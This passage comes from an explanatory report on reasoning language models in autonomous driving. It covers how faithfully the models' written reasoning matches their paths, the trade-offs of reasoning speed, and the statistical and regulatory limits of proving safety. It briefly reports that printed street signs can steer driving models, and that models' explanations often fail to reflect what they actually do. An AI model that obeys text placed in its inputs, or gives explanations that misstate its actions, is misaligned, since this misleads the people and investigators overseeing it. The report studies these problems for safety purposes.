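Researchers recorded 1,000 unusual situations over two years for a dataset called KITScenes LongTail, including road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. They used a small language program to pick out four steering and acceleration actions from each model's written reasoning, and compared these with the path the model then produced. They also scored each path from 0 to 10, giving up to 10 for a path like an expert driver's, up to 7 for the right manoeuvre at the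 wrong speed, up to 4 for a reasonable path that does not follow the instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash.

Finally, they discarded each model's path and used simple equations of motion to carry out the actions it had written down.

| Model | Scenes where the path matched every written action | Score of the model's own path | Score of the written actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
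| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

Even the most consistent model, Cosmos-Reason2, failed to carry out at least one of its written actions in half of the scenes. The measure is strict, because a single mismatch among four actions makes the whole scene count as a failure. When actions were counted individually, between 50 and 77 percent matched. For eight of the ten models, the written actions scored better than the path. The difference was large for weak planners such as Molmo2-ER and very small for GPT-5.6 Luna.

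The two Alpamayo models, which are also the best planners, are the exceptions. Their paths score higher than their written reasoning. Some of that difference may come from the crude equations, since even the expert drivers' actions score only 5.93 when run through them.

Wagner and colleagues then hid the reasoning from Alpamayo 2's action decoder, and the path score barely changed, from 5.06 to 5.10. When they replaced the reasoning with nonsense, the paths stayed largely sensible. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that Alpamayo's action decoder draws on everything the language model has stored, including its data on the images. This probably explains the results, because the decoder can produce a path from the images without using the words.

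Levesque complained that a machine that can recite the right principles is no use unless they guide what it does. These experiments measure that problem. A car that writes "the lane is closed ahead, so I will slow down" but keeps its speed has the relevant knowledge and does not act on it.

Wagner and colleagues are more hopeful. They think a model's written reasoning is more useful for checking the model than people had assumed, because it usually describes a better action than the one the model took. That seems right for developers looking for ability the model has but doesn't use, but wrong for crash investigators. If the model would have produced much the same path without its explanation, the explanation is poor evidence of why the car did what it did.

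The study has other limits. Other road users did not react to the paths, and the score correlates only moderately with results from interactive simulation (0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation). The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in so many other ways. The researchers conclude that reasoning models handle rare scenes better than models without reasoning, but AutoVLA, a reasoning model, scored below two of the three others.

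### What the explanations are good for

The *nuReasoning* experiments were better controlled. Huang and colleagues trained several copies of one planner on the same clips and changed only whether the copies also learned from explanations. These covered where things were, why the driver acted as they did, and what would have happened otherwise. The planner's score combines five measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

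score = 100 × no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human driver)

The first two measures multiply the rest, so a path that hits something or leaves the road loses most or all of its points. The explanations raised the planner's score from 65.0 to 73.1. None of the copies wrote reasoning while driving, so the benefit came entirely from training.

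In a separate test, the researchers had a version of the planner write out its reasoning first. It scored 70.2, against 70.9 for a matching version that did not, and took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.2. A car moving at 20 metres a second would travel 34 metres before it had a plan, instead of 4 metres.

This helps to reconcile Nvidia's results with those of Wagner and colleagues. Training on explanations seems to improve a planner, but having it write them while driving seems to add little. The planner could therefore skip writing them and respond faster, though people would then have no explanations to read.

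The gain is weaker evidence of common sense than it seems. Explanations of positions and distances alone raised the score to 70.6, almost exactly as much as explanations of decisions alone, so much of the gain may have come from ordinary geometry. Half of the bracketed part of the score also depends on similarity to a human driver, though the fully trained planner still came first when the researchers changed the weights.

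The planner also depended heavily on having trained on similar scenes. When the researchers limited work zones to a fifth of the training clips, the score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. They also used fewer clips overall in that test, which may account for some of the drop. But a planner that understood roadworks in general should not need so many examples of them, and Waymo's cars kept failing in work zones.

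### Deciding when to think

If careful reasoning is slow, a car could save it for difficult scenes. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with a small network, the arbiter, that rates each scene's complexity from the camera image. The planner decides immediately in simple scenes. In complex ones, it first fills in a fixed form covering the conditions, critical objects, free lanes and intended action.

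A conventional program checks the form against a list of rules. For example, if the form includes an obstacle in the car's path, the decision must be to slow down or stop. Yang and colleagues used the same rules to reward the planner in training, which raised the share of complex scenes that passed the check from 62 to 97 percent. They then tested the planner on six sets of difficult scenes from other sources.

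| | Own test set | Average of the six outside sets | Rain or snow | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right driving decision | 80.1% | 65.5% | 59.7% | 56.9% |
| Form and decision consistent | 97.2% | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| Complex scenes the arbiter rated simple | 6.7% | 25.1% | 33.8% | 38.6% |

Each outside set has only about 100 scenes, so the figures for single sets could easily be off by eight points or so, but the overall decline is clear. The consistency score also misses some serious errors, since a planner that overlooks a pedestrian, leaves her off the form and drives on would get a perfect score. And because the planner had trained on those same rules, its 97 percent mainly shows that it had learned to satisfy them.

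The last row is the most worrying because the planner reasons only if the arbiter rates the scene as complex, and in unfamiliar territory the arbiter missed a quarter of complex scenes. It did worst on traffic signs, apparently because they are small, near the edge of the picture and away from the car's path. As with remote assistance, the car gets no help if the software fails to detect that help is needed.

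Reasoning about every scene was slower and lowered the share of right decisions from 80.1 to 77.9 percent. In one example, the planner described a nonexistent hazard on an empty road and then made an unnecessary cautious manoeuvre.

### New ways to go wrong

Older planners did not make errors like that imaginary hazard. An older system might have mistaken a shadow for an object, but a language model can produce a fluent, specific and false account of a scene with no sign that it is a guess. Engineers and remote staff who read such an account may trust it more than a bare confidence score.

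Developers train language models to follow written instructions, so writing in the street can also mislead a car that uses one. A person knows that a slogan on a T-shirt is not addressed to drivers, and that a handmade sign does not overrule a red light. A model cannot reliably tell text that describes the world from text that it should obey. In 2025, Luis Burbano, Alvaro Cardenas and colleagues showed that printed signs could change the decisions of driving systems based on such models, in simulation and on a small robotic car. Developers cannot make the car ignore all text, because temporary signs carry the information that Waymo's cars missed in Phoenix.

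Sharing models also makes errors harder to catch. Waymo uses one foundation model as the basis for the software that drives the car, the simulator that tests it and the "critic" that looks for bad driving. The company warns that without a rigorous critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". But if the foundation model misinterprets a police traffic break, the driving software may make the mistake, the simulator may never test for it and the critic may miss it. Companies that build on the same general model could all share the same flaw.

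The validation layer is meant to catch mistakes made by the rest of the system. Waymo says it checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws, but also calls it an "AI-based safety system" that uses machine learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it differs considerably from the small, fully verified monitor that Sha had in mind. It may catch more mistakes than a simple monitor would, but it is also harder to prove correct.

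### Has the problem been solved or moved?

Cummings's claim that machine learning fundamentally lacks top-down reasoning was reasonable in 2021 but is now too strong. Current models have a great deal of everyday knowledge and can often apply it to a scene described to them. They are weaker at connecting that knowledge to what the cameras show and at applying it quickly enough to steer the vehicle. Better engineering could plausibly fix both problems, so critics can no longer claim that a machine cannot have the knowledge at all, though their more practical claim that nobody should count on it in an emergency still holds.

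Developers can get some of the benefit at little risk by using these models away from the car. Huang and colleagues had Gemini search Motional's driving logs for unusual scenes, and human experts confirmed 82 percent of its picks. Slow answers do no harm in this kind of search, and people can discard wrong ones. But a planner trained on those scenes still learns from a finite collection, so the long tail remains a problem. Only a model that reasons while driving could deal with a scene that nobody collected.

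On the road, a cautious system would let the language model's hints make the car slow down, hold back or request help, but never overrule a safety limit. Waymo's burning-vehicle example works this way, and the same approach would suit floods and traffic breaks. False alarms would waste some time and create some risk of being hit from behind. The system would also leave Brachman and Levesque's car waiting at the broken traffic light, because getting past it means deciding that a rule doesn't apply. A hint that relaxes a rule is much more dangerous when it is wrong, and today's evidence is far too weak to allow one without a person's approval.

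Waymo's fleet is the largest practical trial so far, and its results are hard to interpret. The company published its two-model design in December 2025. Its cars drove into floodwater the following April and May, and on 6 November 2026 one tried to pass the police during a traffic break. The language model may have failed to recognise what the patrol cars were doing, recognised it too late, or produced a correct hint that the rest of the software outweighed. Each fault would need a different repair, and Waymo has not disclosed which occurred.

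## What must be shown before such a system is given control?

The most obvious proof of safety is a long record without accidents. A fleet of cars can build such a record for ordinary crashes in months, but needs hundreds of millions of miles to build one for fatal crashes. No manufacturer can build one for the failures that bring down airliners.

### What test miles can prove

Suppose a car is involved in a death at an unknown rate of *r* per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is:

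(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*rn*)

If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, the rate could still be high and the fleet lucky. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which such a clean run would have had less than a 5 percent chance:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

A clean run of *n* miles therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

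In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance is about 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Reported injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only 3.9 million injury-free miles.

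The website Driverless Future objects that such calculations should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By its figures, there are about 8 percent fewer fatal crashes than deaths, so the requirement would rise to roughly 300 million miles.

The 275 million miles also have to be free of deaths. After one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and after two to about 580 million. Waymo must have passed 275 million driverless miles in July 2026, but a person died in the 98 mph Tesla crash in San Francisco that also involved an empty Waymo. That death counts even though the Waymo was not at fault, because the death rate for human drivers also includes crashes in which most of the drivers involved were not at fault.

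Showing that a car is *better* than human drivers usually takes longer. For a fleet with a death rate 20 percent below the human one, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 11 billion miles would give an 80 percent chance of proving it. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small counts. The error is small for the 11 billion figure, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, but it is large for a much safer car. If the death rate were 80 percent below the human one, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give 177 million miles, which is less than even a perfect car would need to prove the same thing. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

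Waymo could drive that far by about the end of 2027. But it has driven most of its miles while running a public taxi service, so Kalra and Paddock were still right that developers could not collect such evidence before releasing their cars.

### A billion flight hours

Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that working life at up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to the usual target of no more than one such failure per billion flight hours.

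A single system that just met the target would run for an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before failing. By the 3/*n* rule, a test with no failures would have to last three times as long. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and got the same 114,000 years for ten copies running side by side.

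Extrapolation may not shorten the test enough to make it practical. Engineers would fix each fault as it appeared, plot how the failure rate fell, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which six fixes cut one program's chance of failing on a given input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend had continued perfectly, the program would have met their target after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults would have been so rare that finding it would have taken about 340,000 years.

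Having separate teams write several versions of the software and using the majority's output does not solve the problem either. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and different versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. Testing can also miss such shared failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would probably contain no joint failure, and engineers who assumed that the versions failed independently would underestimate the risk more than 300-fold.

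Aviation therefore relies mainly on reasons to think that a system has no dangerous faults. Engineers analyse the hazards, write requirements that deal with them, check the program against the requirements and add redundancy in case parts break. Testing then supports a judgement they have already formed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *n* hours without a failure give only about even odds of another *n* if nothing else is known about the system. If the engineers were already 95 percent confident that it had no dangerous faults, the same test would make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. A test of 10,000 hours could then support the 100,000 hours that a small fleet might fly in its first year, and that year's experience would support a larger fleet in the next.

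A taxi company could expand in the same way, and to some extent Waymo has. The difficulty is justifying the 95 percent, which has to come from an understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone understands learned components well enough to claim it.

#### Evidence about last month's software

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. A software update makes it slightly different, and the old record applies only as far as engineers can show that the change did what they intended and nothing else. Waymo's August 2025 release and the A320 update that was vulnerable to solar radiation both had unintended effects. Kalra and Paddock warned that verifying a change in performance only by driving would take many millions of miles. At its present rate, Waymo would need more than two and a half years to drive 580 million miles, and it updates its software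 much more often than that.

Miles driven before an update are still useful evidence. If the update affects only how the car parks, its record at junctions should carry over almost entirely. Engineers can make that argument for a conventional program by tracing what the changed lines affect. Retraining a neural network can alter millions of numbers at once, so it is much harder to show that any given part of the car's behaviour is unaffected.

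### From hazard to paperwork

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, and the evidence they demand depends on the harm a failure could do. Engineers classify each possible failure by severity, which determines the target failure rate for the system and the development assurance level for its software. The software standard, DO-178C, lists objectives for each level.

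| Worst effect of a failure | Target, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter by itself |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | No requirement |

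A mistake in the first column weakens everything to its right, which is why Boeing's rating of "major" for MCAS mattered so much.

At the stricter levels, engineers also trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They must justify or remove any code that doesn't trace to a requirement, because it might do something nobody wanted.

This does not work for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, gives three reasons why. Nobody can write a full requirement for what a runway looks like, which is the reason for using a network. No individual number inside the network corresponds to a requirement. The rules for how much of the code tests must exercise also lose their meaning, because every input uses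 all of the network's artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage and reveal almost nothing.

The traditional method can also miss errors in the specification itself. The logic that kept the A320's reversers locked at Warsaw did what its designers had specified, so tracing would not have exposed the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby write that identifying what a design assumes about its environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the process. People supply an aircraft's common sense by reviewing those assumptions, which the paperwork sets out for them.

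### What aviation has settled by late 2026

Regulators have agreed on where learned components may not be used, but not yet on how to approve them for the most critical jobs.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept only networks that engineers train beforehand on labelled examples, and no learned component that needs level A or B. If the hardware or software that runs the network changes, the applicant has to work out which parts of the assessment to repeat. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that in November 2025 it had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to systems that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present, with comments open until 12 August. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the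 Cockpit*, reports that the agency is now moving towards separate requirements for each area of aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration is working from individual projects instead of writing general rules first. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that conventional methods rely on the designer being able to explain every aspect of the design. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once installed, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses. It also tells people to treat AI as an algorithm, never as a copilot, so that responsibility stays with the designer.

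Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a very modest example, a small neural network built by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The FAA agreed on a way to show that the network complies with the rules. It needs only level D, because the pilot can ignore its recommendation. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, and AVweb's *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* notes that a bill on certifying new kinds of aircraft has no provisions specific to AI.

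Both authorities have been waiting for a standard from a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) describes a draft that covers only networks that stay fixed after training, and nothing above level C. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming for June 2026, but in October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

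There is still no generally accepted way to approve a learned component whose failure could destroy an airliner. Yet thousands of driverless taxis already rely on learned components to recognise pedestrians, and a failure there can also kill. This difference in treatment is partly reasonable, because a car can usually stop, carries few people, and replaces human drivers, who kill far more people than airline pilots do. But the road industry has not found a way to prove these components safe either.

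### Standards for hazards without a fault

The car industry's main standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, deals with parts that break and programs that don't do what their designers specified. It would have helped little at Thule, where the equipment worked as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that remain when nothing is broken, either because the sensors, software or design are not good enough for a situation or because people misuse the system in a way the maker could have foreseen.

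Under ISO 21448, engineers look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun or a towed pickup facing the wrong way, and sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They redesign or restrict the system to address the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown hazardous ones through analysis, simulation and driving. They aim to make both groups acceptably small.

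That comes closer to the problem of common sense than anything in the older standards, but the search for unknown hazards is limited by Koopman's arithmetic. The 3/*n* rule can at least put an upper limit on how often new hazards turn up. If a fleet drives 30 million miles without meeting a new kind of dangerous situation, new kinds probably turn up less than once every 10 million miles. The limit applies only to the places and seasons in which the fleet drove, and the manufacturer decides what counts as acceptable.

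UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, concerns the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company might claim that its cars will not enter dangerous floodwater. It would support this by arguing that the cars detect standing water, that they stop whenever they cannot judge its depth, and that the company keeps them off low-lying roads in heavy rain. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A reviewer could ask why the cars should be expected to stop for water of unknown depth on a road with a 40 mph limit, where Waymo's car in San Antonio went wrong.

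UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards and bad arguments that a company must either address or justify setting aside. These lists are common sense that other people have written down, often after an accident. The standard also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in service that would reveal a false assumption. But it sets no pass mark, and a well-organized argument can still leave out whatever its writers and assessors failed to imagine. US federal law does not require companies to follow UL 4600 or ISO 21448.

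### Recall afterwards or approval first

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. The federal standards cover such things as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests how well an automated driving system drives. NHTSA usually acts after sale, by investigating defects and seeking recalls. States can demand more. California requires permits, so it could bar Waymo from its freeways. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a national programme for reviewing automated vehicles, but companies would not have had to join.

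Most other large car markets use type approval, in which an authority has to approve a model before anyone can sell it.

| | What comes before public use | Standard of driving | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker's own certification, plus state permits in some places | None in federal rules | In force |
| UN, motorway lane-keeping | Type approval with an audit and tests | A competent and careful human driver | In force since 2021, and extended to 130 km/h in 2023 |
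| UN, automated driving in general | An audited safety case, tests and monitoring in service | A competent and careful human driver | Working party approved a draft in January 2026 for a vote planned for June |
| European Union | Type approval with an audit, tests and reports from service | Indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours | Adopted in 2022 for up to 1,500 vehicles of a type a year |
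| Britain | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Careful and competent human drivers, or safer roads overall | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026 |

Approval under the European limit cannot rest on test driving. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a rate of one death per 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. No company could drive that far before approval, so the authority has to judge the maker's processes and arguments, much as aviation authorities do. Requiring approval first therefore doesn't guarantee better evidence about the car, but it lets an outsider question the maker's argument before the car puts passengers and pedestrians at risk.

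Britain's test is the most relevant to common sense. Under the 2024 Act, ministers must write safety principles that aim either for automated vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" or for safer roads overall. The phrase resembles the existing law on careless driving, in which a court asks whether someone drove as a competent and careful driver would. Such a driver is sober and awake, so this is a higher standard than the average human driver in Waymo's crash comparisons. It also covers behaviour that causes no crash, such as trying to pass a police traffic break, which a careful and competent driver would not do.

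After an incident, a court can use its own common sense to apply the phrase "careful and competent". But an approval authority has to turn the phrase into measurements in advance, and nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers. The second option, safer roads overall, is much easier to measure, but a fleet with an excellent crash record could meet that standard and still keep misunderstanding the police.

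### Does anyone test for common sense?

None of these regimes tests for common sense directly. The UN's lane-keeping rules, for example, use a model driver to decide which collisions a competent and careful driver could avoid when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. This is a sensible way to judge an emergency stop, but the model includes no knowledge of the world.

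Human driving tests don't measure much common sense. The British practical test lasts about 40 minutes, and few candidates meet a flood or a funeral procession. Examiners can leave such things out because a 17-year-old already has years of experience with water, crowds and police officers, which a machine that passes the same test may lack.

An authority could test a system on unusual scenes that it kept secret from developers and for which ordinary people agreed on the right response. By the 3/*n* rule, a system that handled 300 of them without a mistake would probably fail in no more than 1 percent of similar scenes. Such a test is affordable, but passing it would be far from enough to approve a car, and would provide little evidence about scenes unlike those in the collection. The test would still catch a system that fails one time in five, and the authority could repeat it with new scenes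 after every major update.

### What a recall proves

A US recall shows that the company has admitted a defect and supplied a remedy, but it doesn't show that the remedy works. The recall's completion rate measures only the share of vehicles that have received the remedy, and a software update can reach 100 percent in days. Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo's whole fleet had received a fix for how its cars behave around school buses.

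The 3/*n* rule gives a better measure if *n* counts encounters instead of miles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet wrongly passed one stopped school bus in 1,000, and the company says its update cut the rate to one in 10,000. Supporting that claim would take 30,000 encounters without a mistake. A large fleet might have that many within weeks during the school term, but someone would have to find every encounter in the cars' logs and check what the car did. NHTSA could ask for this evidence before it accepted a fix.

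Reverting to older software is often the repair with the best evidence behind it. Most of the A320s in the 2025 recall went back to their previous version, which already had a long record in service. This works only when an update caused the fault. No earlier Waymo release is known to have handled floods properly, so the company has to write new software, which won't get its first real test until there is heavy rain.
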